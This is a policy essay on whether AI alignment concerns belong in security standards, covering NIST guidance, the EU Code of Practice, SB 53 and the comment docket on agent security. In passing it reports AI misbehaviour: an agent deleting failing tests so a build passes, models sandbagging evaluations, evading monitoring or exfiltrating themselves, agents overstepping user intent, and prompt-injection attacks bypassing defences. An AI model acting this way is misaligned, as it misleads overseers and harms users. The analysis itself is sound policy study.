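Later writers have extended the charge. *What just happened?*, a 2026 post, accuses alignment researchers themselves of helping the three leading companies to push towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, "under the banner of safety". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, is more relevant to standards. It argues that AI companies use terms from safety engineering without their technical meaning. In older industries a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers can tie it to a number, and the strictest level the paper cites allows a safety function to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. AI companies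 now use the term for claims such as a model not causing "large-scale catastrophe", with no number attached. Officials responsible for managing risk may hear the familiar term and approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety".

In a separate statement on the British renaming, Khlaaf (2025) warned that superficial scrutiny in the name of security would give AI systems "a clean chit" before they were ready for defence use. She wanted independent evaluation, kept separate from partnerships with industry.

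This work's criticism also applies to alignment researchers who cite it. Khlaaf and Myers West call existential risk from AI speculative, and they count organisations focused on AI safety among those that have confused the vocabulary. By their reasoning, a standard that instructed firms to "address misalignment" without a measurable threshold would be an example of the emptying they describe.

Supporters can reply that companies already call their products safe without any standard. A written requirement gives a customer or a court something specific to check the claim against. Benchmark results also leave some room for hope, since tests of how a model tends to behave were less prone to safetywashing than tests of what it knows. Ren and colleagues caution, though, against relying on that distinction without measuring each test. Standards that demanded long observation of an agent's behaviour,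 as Mallah proposed, would be harder to meet by accident.

The reply is weaker where compliance itself has legal value. The Box Commons told NIST that Colorado's AI law offers an affirmative defence, an argument that defeats liability, to firms that comply with a recognised risk-management framework. It gave this as a reason for NIST to write a standard for behavioural safety, but a sceptic would worry that a firm could gain the defence by meeting a weak standard even if its agents misbehaved. Studies of what organisations do after they adopt a standard bear on how often firms comply only on paper.

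### Extinction and the annual report

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks modest proposals do harm because of what listeners infer from them. His example in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* is SB 1047, a California bill that he says more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. Soares had advised the drafters to be far more explicit about extinction and to ask for rules with real force. He noted that politicians such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry, and he found this understandable, since people who really believed that everyone might die would hardly ask for an annual report.

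Soares was writing about bills and private conversations, but his reasoning applies at least as strongly to a consultation on agent security. A commenter who asks NIST for expiring credentials and tamper-evident logs makes the danger sound about as serious as an ordinary security problem, such as a weak password.

Soares's evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one cited a lack of time. Soares admits that the evidence is partly filtered, since most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. Praising a book also doesn't commit anyone to a policy. A friend who helped write SB 1047 drew the opposite lesson from its failure, that a slightly milder bill might have passed, and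 Soares concedes that the episode fits both readings. The endorsements later shifted the friend's view a little, but didn't convince the friend that the bill should have been bolder.

Alfour (2026) gives another reason for bluntness in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*. He originated a campaign on extinction risk for the advocacy group ControlAI, and he says most policymakers have never heard of the danger. In his view, policy organisations act as if policymakers had heard of it and needed persuading, so the organisations worry about looking respectable. If he is right, a technical comment that leaves out extinction wastes a chance to tell an official something new.

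The most direct reply came from *The AI Security era has begun*, which the AI policy newsletter Transformer published on the day of the British announcement. It presented the new name as a return to catastrophic risk. It argued that people had put bias and ethics under the heading of AI safety since 2023, and that Republicans were rejecting all of AI safety because they disliked one part of it. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said the institute still took seriously risks "like maintaining oversight and control of AGI-like systems".

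Hogarth's remark matters, but the official documents focused on human wrongdoers. All the examples in the announcement involved them, as did those in the technology secretary's letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later (Kyle, 2025). NIST's notice on agent security followed the same pattern, with weapons as its example of catastrophe. Security framing seems to preserve the idea of catastrophe fairly well when a criminal or a hostile state is behind it, but less well when the AI system itself is the source, which is the case that worries Soares.

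Advocates who raise misalignment through NIST or ISO will mostly deal with information security professionals, who turn threats into routine work that they can score, patch and audit. Sceptics fear that this will make misalignment seem less urgent. According to *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on the work of Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, anyone who persuades an audience that an issue is a security threat gains legitimacy for extraordinary measures. That theory would predict that the security label makes misalignment seem more urgent, with the risk that governments use it to justify authoritarian measures, but it deals with threats to a state's survival.

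Routine concerns may still lead officials to larger ones. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes an old fear among safety advocates that everyday worries would push existential risk out of legislation, and the contrary hope that those worries would lead people to care about it. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First said that people who talk about present harms may also believe in the larger danger. Similarly, a security officer who has cleaned up after an agent that deleted its own tests might be more open to a warning about loss of control. This is plausible, but establishing it would require interviews with such officers.

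### What the critics of the renaming wanted to keep

Much of the published criticism of the turn from safety to security dates from February 2025, when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and most of the critics were defending work on issues other than misalignment. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He also raised discrimination and privacy in comments to Fortune (2025). Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact told UKTN (2025) that the government was neglecting transparency, and he worried that the largest internet platforms would be left to decide what data trains AI models.

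The broadest complaint came from Rachovitsa (2025), a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham. In *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, she wrote that Britain and the United States were "erasing the vernacular and expertise of AI safety altogether". She includes in this loss the principles of fairness, non-discrimination and accountability that governments had endorsed through the OECD and UNESCO. She also argues that risks remain speculative until somebody researches them, so an institute that stops looking for a harm can keep calling it hypothetical. That reasoning would apply to misalignment, although her examples are mostly social harms.

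British officials disputed that much had changed. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and his department told UKTN that bias and freedom of speech had never been priorities.

Of these critics, only the Center for AI Policy made deception and resistance to shutdown central to its objection. The others' objections don't necessarily support scepticism of the security route, because an institute could drop all its research on bias and still do excellent work on loss of control. Keeping the word "safety" also had a drawback. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* argues that the Trump administration and technology interests had tied "AI safety" to "wokeness" and used the association to dismiss fears of unemployment, disempowerment and extinction.

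### Incomplete language and crowding out

The criticism mixes two claims with very different consequences. The first is that security language is incomplete because it fails to describe some misalignment. This is almost certainly true, and Mallah's effort to stretch the idea of an insider threat suggests that supporters know it. The remedy is to write other documents as well, and standards work does no damage in the meantime. The second, much stronger claim is that security language crowds out better language, so that once misalignment appears in a security document, people discuss it less, or in weaker terms, everywhere else. In that case, advocates could leave the concern worse off than if they had done no standards work.

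Rachovitsa comes closest to the stronger claim. She cites the NIST instructions that told outside partners to drop "AI safety" and related terms, the rewording of the British institute's public materials, and an attempt by the American and British governments to rename the international network of AI safety institutes, which the network rejected. This suggests that officials were removing one vocabulary while promoting another, but it doesn't show that alignment advocates contributed by talking about security. Transformer attributed the British change mainly to a wish to please the new American administration, and officials would probably have dropped the old terms even if no alignment researcher had ever answered a security consultation.

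The British institute offers evidence against crowding out. Geoffrey Irving, its departing chief scientist, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that by the end he was spending about a fifth of his time on alignment and most of the rest advising research teams, with a focus on catastrophic risk. When the institute began research on controlling AI systems that might be misaligned, no developer had such protections, so its researchers had to simulate defences and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind. Irving thought the room for useful government action had seemed to shrink for a time but had recently "expanded enormously". He was also recruiting for the institute and staying on as an adviser, which gave him reason to describe it favourably. His account is about researchers with their own budget and mandate, which standards drafters lack.

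Direct evidence of crowding out would be a drafting committee or ministry stating in writing that it turned down a proposal on misalignment because a security standard already covered the subject. Researchers could also compare what advocacy groups write before and after they take up standards work, using forums that aren't limited to security, such as parliamentary inquiries. If the groups stopped mentioning loss of control there, the habit of leaving it out would have spread beyond their standards documents.

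Comparing institutes that kept "safety" in their names with those that dropped it would help less than it seems, because any difference in alignment work could reflect differences in money. Rachovitsa counts eight government institutes but considers only the British one amply resourced.

NIST removed "AI safety" from its consortium agreement before it published the notice on agent security, so the notice cannot have crowded out the term.

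## The case for putting the effort elsewhere

An alignment researcher may think that security standards do no harm and still decline to work on them, because committee work takes time she could spend on research, legislation or a job at a regulator. Since 2025, several other documents have described the danger properly and carried more force than the standards, which strengthens her objection.

### What the European Code contains

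The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet them. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission published the code in July 2025, three weeks before the duties began to apply.

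Signatories have to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the official text, describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it lists include misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed, none of which needs an attacker.

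The drafters wrote "risk modelling" instead of "threat modelling" because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Their definition of insider threats includes AI models, and one of its examples is a model that copies itself out of the developer's storage. Eight months later, Mallah was still trying to persuade NIST of a similar idea.

Each signatory has to write a framework that sets risk levels and the safeguards needed at each, and estimate when its models will exceed the highest level they have reached so far. It must complete a full assessment before putting any model on the market, using tests that minimise the chance that the model deceives the testers, for example by underperforming on purpose. Getting half of these requirements into a security standard would be a very good result for an advocate.

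The Code also has legal weight. The Commission recognised it as an official compliance tool on 1 August 2025, and MLex (2025) listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and xAI among the first signatories. There were about 26 in all (Euronews, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025). Meta refused to sign but still has to comply with the Act. The Commission said it would concentrate on whether signatories kept to the Code.

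Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 for newer models, and models already on the market have another year. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

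In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. So a regulator with the power to fine developers was asking them about something close to loss of control, and no security standard was involved.

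The Code also has weaknesses. Three AI policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to check those claims and, where necessary, to go beyond information requests to evaluations, market removal and fines.

The Code also covers few companies. It applies to models, not to the systems other firms build with them, and its chairs wrote that they had drafted the safety chapter with about 5 to 15 providers in mind. The software company whose agent deleted its failing tests would have no duties under the Code.

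### American laws and promises

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The listed causes include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

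Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. These include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided it does so outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This definition is much closer to what alignment researchers fear than the US legal definition of a security incident, but the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for the companies concerned. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

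Some developers wrote about misalignment in their safety frameworks before any law required it. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's framework proposed automated monitoring for models that could reason well enough to undermine human control. A researcher who works on such a framework inside the company can directly influence a leading developer, and Cihon thought standards were weakest among leading developers. But a company can rewrite its own framework when commercial pressure grows. Signatories of the European Code can too, although they have to notify the AI Office of the framework and record how and why they changed it.

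The newest document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from the conservative news site The Western Journal, quotes much of the text. Each company is to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment", in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that its models "do not hack or ...". An internal team and then an outside auditor are to check these controls, and an independent committee of the board is to receive the reports.

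The promise about unintended access would cover an uncompromised agent that used an administrator's password without permission. As quoted in The Western Journal, none of the four layers mentions keeping the ability to shut a model down. The accord also specifies no single testing method or common auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company decides for itself what monitoring alignment involves. Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about safety terms without thresholds applies here too.

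Advocates of a slowdown think the measures in all of these documents are too weak. The campaign "Pacing the Frontier" called in July 2026 for a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI development. Some researchers have gone further and drafted an international agreement to prevent the development of superintelligence, in the alignment researchers' sense, until it can be done safely. They accept that this would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but think racing is worse. People who hold this view think a clause about agents in a security standard would achieve little because developers would keep going at the same speed.

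Their chances may have improved in November. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU had renewed its push for a global AI pact after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said a pact would take time.

### What taking part costs

ISO estimates that a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. NIST can be faster because it doesn't need a vote. It published its guidance on AI incidents in October 2026, 15 months after the White House plan that recommended it.

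The European standards for the AI Act have taken longer. The Commission requested them from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, and the two bodies gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. The first result came more than three years later, on 19 October 2026, when the Commission announced that the Official Journal had published the reference to EN 18286, a standard on quality management (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026).

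Quality management concerns how a company organises its work. The drafts that would matter more for a misaligned agent, such as those on human oversight, risk management and cybersecurity, were further behind. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that by early 2026 these drafts had not reached public enquiry, when outsiders can comment. CEN and CENELEC hoped to finish by the end of the year. To save time, they decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive enquiry vote, which leaves outsiders less opportunity to correct a bad draft.

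The delay also held up the law. The requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, were due to apply from August 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) explains that without a postponement, companies would have faced duties whose technical specifications did not yet exist. The EU moved the date to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the amending regulation gives late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. The new dates apply whether or not the remaining standards are ready.

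Standards bodies generally don't pay the experts who write for them. The experts' employers do, which gives large companies an advantage unrelated to the quality of their arguments. In 2019 Cihon found leading AI organisations almost absent from the American and British committees. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found a very different situation in Europe. The group interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting and described independent experts and civil society as "out-numbered, under-funded". Its researcher Bram Vranken told Euronews (2025) that delegating public policy on AI to a private body was "deeply problematic". These are a campaign group's judgments, but they fit what one would expect when employers pay the experts.

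Outsiders have difficulty checking how the EU's AI standards are drafted. The Commission has said that participants in JTC 21, the committee drafting them, share the minutes and the list of members among themselves, and it cited data protection and copyright as reasons for not publishing the minutes. After a complaint, the office of the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, pointed out that the EU's highest court had found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards but had not decided whether this extends to drafting documents. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent.

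Confidentiality affects participants as well. Nannini and colleagues, one of whom works for the AI risk organisation SaferAI, studied the January 2026 working drafts, but the restrictions allowed them to describe most of the drafts only by subject. They had to infer from the Act what each one would need to contain. An advocate who spots a weak clause on oversight therefore can't publish it and ask other alignment researchers for help.

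Their paper also suggests how people close to this work think about misalignment. It identifies the risk that agents trained by reinforcement learning may learn to evade oversight, and treats this as a compliance problem. But a footnote on the meaning of "full autonomy" places a system that modifies its own goals without outside control in "the domain of science fiction". A committee of people with these views might write a useful requirement about oversight and still reject a clause about an agent's aims. The paper cites a report by The Future Society, a policy non-profit, which concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". The Future Society later signed the letter asking EU leaders to enforce the Code.

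Consensus gives a small participant some power. ISO defines it as the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the concerned interests, so a well-prepared objector can delay a weak clause. Experts who can't agree on a method for showing that a type of system is safe may also leave it out of the standard. A company would then have to find another way to show that it complies with the law. But objecting only works for someone who keeps taking part, often for years.

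The Code was drafted differently. The chairs of its safety chapter describe nine months of drafting rounds, difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, and they called the result the best framework of its kind in the world. They had obvious reasons to praise it, but few standards committees could have agreed on a comparable text so quickly. Independent experts wrote the text, so they could take account of more than a thousand contributors without needing each one's consent. This also makes the comparison a little unfair to standards, because an ordinary contributor to the Code was one voice among more than a thousand, and most alignment researchers will never get the chance to be a chair.

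The chairs expected staff to be the next shortage. They supported proposals to enlarge the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people and its whole AI Act implementation team to 200, and warned that the Commission would have to recruit far more actively to attract technical experts. An alignment researcher who took one of those jobs could examine developers' evidence of loss-of-control risk, which makes the job a fairly direct alternative to spending those years on a standards committee.

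### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose an organisation has to choose between sending NIST a comment, taking a seat on a standards committee and campaigning for a law. It could estimate the value of each as follows:

risk removed per person-year = (extra chance of adoption × share of developers affected × risk removed at those developers) ÷ person-years

"Developers" here means the companies that train the most capable models, and "risk" means the chance that one of their models causes a catastrophe through misalignment. The extra chance is the difference the organisation makes. If officials would have included the clause anyway, it is zero. **Every input in the table is invented.**

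| Invented input | Standards comment | Committee seat | Campaign for a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of adoption | 10% | 30% | 2% |
| Share of developers affected | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Risk removed at those developers | 0.5% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Person-years | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| **Risk removed per person-year** | **0.25%** | **0.05%** | **0.09%** |

For the comment, 10% of 50% of 0.5% is 0.025%, and dividing by a tenth of a person-year gives 0.25% per person-year. On these figures the comment is almost three times as good as the campaign, and the committee seat is about half as good as the campaign. The comment does well because it takes only about five weeks.

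Doubling any of the first three inputs doubles the result, so the important difference between the inputs is how wrong each guess could be. The organisation can probably estimate its own working time to within a factor of two, and it can form a rough view of the chance of adoption from what happened to earlier comments. It knows far less about how much risk a clause removes. A clause might remove 2% if it leads a developer to look for attempts to evade oversight and fix what it finds, but nothing if the compliance department can satisfy it by pointing to logs it already keeps.

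With the other inputs unchanged, the comment beats the campaign only if its clause removes more than 0.18% of the risk. The law's figure is just as uncertain. If the law leads developers to publish documents and change little else, it might remove 1% of the risk instead of 10%. The campaign's result then falls to 0.009%, and even the committee seat is better. Both comparisons depend mainly on the share of risk removed, the input for which supporters of either route have the least evidence.

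The result per person-year can also mislead, because sending the same agency ten comments wouldn't have ten times the effect. The comment's total contribution is 0.025%, and the campaign's is 0.18%. On these estimates, an organisation with two years of staff time should spend five weeks on the comment and nearly all the rest on the law. The estimates don't justify the committee seat.

All of this assumes that the clause does no harm. Anyone who expects a weak clause to crowd out better ones should enter a negative figure for the risk removed, and the less time the comment takes, the worse its result per person-year will then look.

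### When laws refer to standards

The strongest reply from supporters of standards is that these routes are connected, so the comparison understates what a standard can do. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they incorporate national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. A NIST definition of misaligned behaviour could therefore end up in a document that state law obliges OpenAI or Anthropic to publish. The White House accord leaves similar openings, since its signatories agreed to meet to "establish standards and best practices" and accepted that turning the accord's steps into law might eventually make sense.

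The connection is tighter in Europe. The Code allows signatories to rely on international standards to the extent that these cover its provisions. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 lets providers of the most capable models use the Code to show compliance only until a harmonised standard is published. A committee with many company experts and no public minutes could therefore one day write the successor to the Code's definition of loss of control.

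A standard isn't about to replace the Code, because the standards that the Commission requested in 2023 concern high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. The European Ombudsman has also asked whether the Commission would consider replacing deficient standards with "common specifications" of its own, so the Commission may have another option if a standard turns out badly. But people who regard the Code as the best text on loss of control still have a reason to care who sits on the committee that might write its replacement.

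This reply supports a smaller effort than its supporters sometimes suggest. The EU's experience shows that a law tied to standards can be held up when the committee is late. Standards can also adopt good wording from other documents. The chairs called their chapter a possible "starting point for global standards", and Cihon had already noted that outsiders can write a specification elsewhere and bring it to ISO later. On that model, most alignment researchers who work on policy would spend their time on the Code, on legislation or at a regulator. A few would learn the committees' procedures and submit the finished wording when a relevant project opened.

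## What happened to misalignment in US guidance, 2024 to May 2026

Good wording in a draft achieves little if the agency removes it from the final version. NIST's record gives some idea of how often this happens, because NIST publishes its drafts and returned to misalignment more than once between April 2024 and May 2026.

### A phrase that lasted three months

The earliest case is AI 600-1, a companion to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework that lists the risks of generative AI. In its response to NIST's consultation on agents, Anthropic (2026) compared the first public draft, from April 2024, with the final version from that July. The draft had a risk category called "Human-AI Configuration", which included "misalignment or mis-specification of goals and/or desired outcomes" and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. It cited research on deceptive models in support.

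In the final version, the same category covers only how people misjudge an AI system or grow attached to it. They may treat it as a person, reject good advice or trust bad advice because it came from a machine, rely on the system too heavily or become emotionally entangled with it. Anthropic concluded that NIST had dropped the language on misalignment entirely.

Anthropic did not explain the cut. Official hostility to the word "safety" is an unlikely cause, because the Biden administration was still in office and had recently set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. The drafters may have removed the phrase because it didn't fit the category, since over-reliance and emotional attachment concern the people who use a system, while a misaligned goal concerns the system. They may also have thought the evidence too thin for a guide aimed at ordinary businesses, since most examples of deceptive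 models in 2024 came from experiments staged by researchers. An advocate would need to propose a separate category for misalignment in the first case and provide evidence from agents in everyday use in the second.

The cut matters to a company that uses the profile as a checklist. Using the final category, the software company whose agent deleted its failing tests would ask whether its engineers trusted the agent too much, which might have led someone to read the agent's changes. The draft would also have prompted the company to ask whether "the build passes" was the right goal to give the agent, and choosing that goal was the original mistake.

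### Four documents that leave the agent out

Anthropic also examined the scope of four other NIST documents on securing AI or on computer security in general.

| Document | Date | Subject | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-218A | July 2024 | Secure development of generative AI | Leaves out deployment and operation |
| AI 800-1, second draft | January 2025 | Deliberate misuse of powerful models | Leaves out accidental harms to public safety |
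| AI 100-2 | March 2025 | Attacks on machine learning | Leaves out failures caused by design flaws |
| SP 800-61, revision 3 | April 2025 | Response to cybersecurity incidents | Gives seven sample incidents, each of which begins with "an attacker" |

The drafters set the scope of each document so that misalignment fell outside it, which differs from diluting a passage on the subject. Anthropic called each of these limits reasonable on its own terms. NIST explained that SP 800-218A followed an older framework for secure software and President Biden's executive order on AI, so the drafters may have had little choice.

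The four boundaries together leave a large gap. Suppose the software company follows all four documents carefully. Its vendor protects the model during development, but the agent deletes the tests once it is in operation. Nobody has misused or attacked the agent. The security team watches for unauthorised access, stolen credentials and strange network traffic, as the incident guidance recommends, and sees an approved agent editing files it is allowed to edit. In Anthropic's words, this guidance "was not built to flag" a system with valid credentials that pursues the wrong goal.

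Anthropic traced the gap to a shared assumption that harm comes from outside adversaries or deliberate misuse. It limited this claim to NIST's work on securing AI systems. The general AI Risk Management Framework also covers safety and reliability, and a company could use it to examine an agent's goals, but a security department is more likely to use the security documents.

### The return of misalignment in January 2026

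In its request for information on AI agents of 8 January 2026, NIST included uncompromised models as a third kind of risk, after attacks and planted backdoors. Such models could threaten one of the three security properties, for example because they "pursue misaligned objectives". NIST excluded comments on people using agents to carry out cyberattacks. The scope had changed since the draft of AI 800-1 a year earlier, which covered misuse and left out accidents.

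The words "misaligned objectives" appear once in the notice, in a parenthesis in the background section. The summary instead mentions "hijacking, backdoor attacks, and other exploits". None of the 24 lettered questions refers to misaligned goals, specification gaming or uncompromised models. Commenters who wanted to raise these subjects had to do so under general questions about security threats, some of which were broad enough to allow it. For instance, NIST asked how organisations undo "unwanted actions" by a deployed agent, which could include actions no attacker caused.

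NIST also referred commenters to its existing publications, including three of the four documents in the table above and AI 600-1, which it recommended for its material on information security. These publications contained little guidance on uncompromised models for commenters to build on.

The notice closely links catastrophe with security vulnerabilities and weapons. NIST introduced the weapons with "i.e." (that is) rather than "e.g." (for example), so it nearly defines catastrophic harm as weapons "or other analogous threats". It did not connect misaligned objectives with catastrophe, although a reader could do so by combining this passage with the one on uncompromised models.

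NIST's web announcement of the consultation used slightly broader wording, referring to models that may "harm security even in the absence of adversarial inputs", without listing the three properties. An official with a broad view of security could include more under that phrase, but the formal notice determines which comments are relevant.

The January text gave misalignment more prominence than the 2024 draft. It made uncompromised models one of three main kinds of risk, whereas the draft had mentioned misalignment in a phrase within a category about people. But the January text was also narrower, because it limited the harm to the traditional security properties and left out deception, which the draft had included. The comparison is rough because a draft profile and a request for comments serve different purposes. Still, it suggests that official vocabulary matters less than supporters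 of either term assume, because NIST removed misalignment while "safety" was in favour and restored it after the government had dropped the word "safety".

The comments that followed could not have caused this change, because NIST wrote the notice before receiving them. If alignment advocates influenced the wording, they did so earlier and by another route, such as contact with staff.

CAISI's interest in promoting adoption helps to explain the narrower framing. It also runs NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, whose stated aims are for agents to be "widely adopted with confidence" and for the United States to keep its technological lead. NIST's January notice also raised the concern that security problems could slow adoption. For an agency with this purpose, a misaligned agent is a problem because it puts customers off. That is a sound reason to work on misalignment, but it gives most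 weight to failures that customers can see.

### What most commenters wrote about

Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, reviewed the comments for the Technology Policy Institute, a research organisation in Washington, and counted over 80 substantive filings. NIST's public docket was considerably larger, probably several hundred submissions, since Amazon's comment is numbered 532.

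They identified ten themes. The left column of the table summarizes them, and the right column is an inference about how much each would help with an agent that nobody has attacked.

| Theme in the filings | Use against an agent that nobody attacked |
|---|---|
| Extend NIST's existing frameworks instead of creating a new one | Little, where those frameworks assume an attacker |
| Treat agents as different from both ordinary software and chatbots | Some, since it explains how an agent can go wrong unaided |
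| Put defences against indirect prompt injection outside the model | Some, since the same defences block forbidden actions |
| Give each agent a verifiable identity | Little, beyond showing which agent acted |
| Use least privilege, isolation and controls at run time | Some, by limiting what the agent can reach |
| Monitor agents continuously | Potentially large, if monitors look at permitted actions |
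| Increase human oversight with autonomy and stakes | Some, for actions that someone has marked as important |
| Keep guidance voluntary and based on risk | None directly |
| Record where data came from and protect its integrity | Little |
| Build shared benchmarks, databases and incident definitions | Potentially large, if the definitions cover authorised agents |

The commenters broadly agreed that the leading threat was indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. Several also agreed that a model's refusal to follow such instructions was not enough, and two policy organisations cited attacks that got past existing defences more than 90% of the time. They wanted at least one fixed control outside the model that the model could not bypass.

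This distrust of the model also helps against misalignment. A control that blocks large unapproved payments works the same way whether an attacker or the agent's own mistaken aim caused the payment. But somebody has to write the rule first. The software company could have forbidden its agent to edit the test files, but didn't because nobody had imagined that the agent would delete them. Wallsten and Oh Lam highlight Boston Consulting Group's remark that security now depends less on a model's output than on the actions a system has permission to take. That shift makes security more practical, but it moves attention away from harm an agent does through permitted actions.

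Commercial interests probably affected the docket too. Identity companies such as Okta asked NIST to treat agents as holders of digital identities, and GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed a naming service for agents that relies on domains. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that whichever design NIST chooses becomes the default and gives its owner a lasting advantage. Firms therefore have a strong reason to write to NIST about identity, and far fewer firms sell a remedy for misaligned goals than sell identity products.

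Industry associations made similar requests. According to Cybersecurity Dive, these included example implementations and a mapping of any new guidance to existing NIST publications. In its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, asked for work on prompt injection, interaction among agents, agent evaluation and reliability in high-stakes uses, the last of which comes closest to misalignment.

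The ten themes may understate how much commenters wrote about misalignment. Wallsten and Oh Lam link to about 70 filings they found noteworthy. The list includes Anthropic, Princeton researchers and the AI Policy Network, but omits the Future of Life Institute (2026), Apollo Research and the Center for a New American Security, which all raised misalignment or loss of control. Someone who read only the newsletter would miss much of the alignment argument in the docket.

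### Anthropic's missing category

Anthropic argued that NIST had no category for a well-functioning, uncompromised agent that stays within its permissions and still does harm, and gave three cases.

A user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user means only the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either. Another agent, which has no access to email, finds that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. A third, barred from the personnel system, works out employees' salaries by combining budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage.

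The deleted emails fit NIST's January category fairly well, because the user lost information and availability suffered. The calendar message is harder to place, since the agent used access it had and damaged no data. Anthropic thinks the salary case involves no breach of confidentiality in the technical sense, because the agent was allowed to read every document it used. Security specialists might answer that they have studied this for decades as the "inference problem" in databases, and that a company that blocks access to the personnel system plainly wants salaries kept confidential. Even so, the usual remedy, checking access to each document, would not have stopped the agent.

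Anthropic's cases are mild. None of the agents hides anything or resists correction, and the deletion instruction is ambiguous enough that a human assistant could have made the same mistake. Anthropic attributes all three harms to the agents' ability to find ways of doing a task that the user did not spell out, which is also what makes them useful. An official can accept this without accepting any theory about what AI systems want. But the official would not learn from these cases that an agent might behave well only when someone is watching, as Mallah had warned in his filing for the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic, which does extensive alignment research, had made the concern easier to accept before NIST's drafters worked on it.

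Anthropic described these as failures in which "nothing malfunctioned", a description that also suits a company that sells agents. A customer who had lost a month of email might call the failure a defect and want the vendor to pay. Anthropic asked NIST for shared vocabulary, not a strict test of what counts as a failure, and warned that overly prescriptive rules could lock in designs too early. Its reason, that the same action can be resourceful in one setting and harmful in another, is true, but a definition without any test would be easy to comply with on paper.

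Anthropic's point about agent memory supports the case for the security route more than its missing category does. Many agents keep a memory of what they learn, and an attacker can plant false information there. An agent can also corrupt its own memory by saving a mistaken conclusion and treating it as settled. Anthropic says both produce the same failure, because any check on the original input finished long before the agent acts. A control that reviews stored beliefs before the agent uses them would therefore help in either case. When an attack and an unprompted failure share a mechanism, security teams can address the failure without discussing misalignment.

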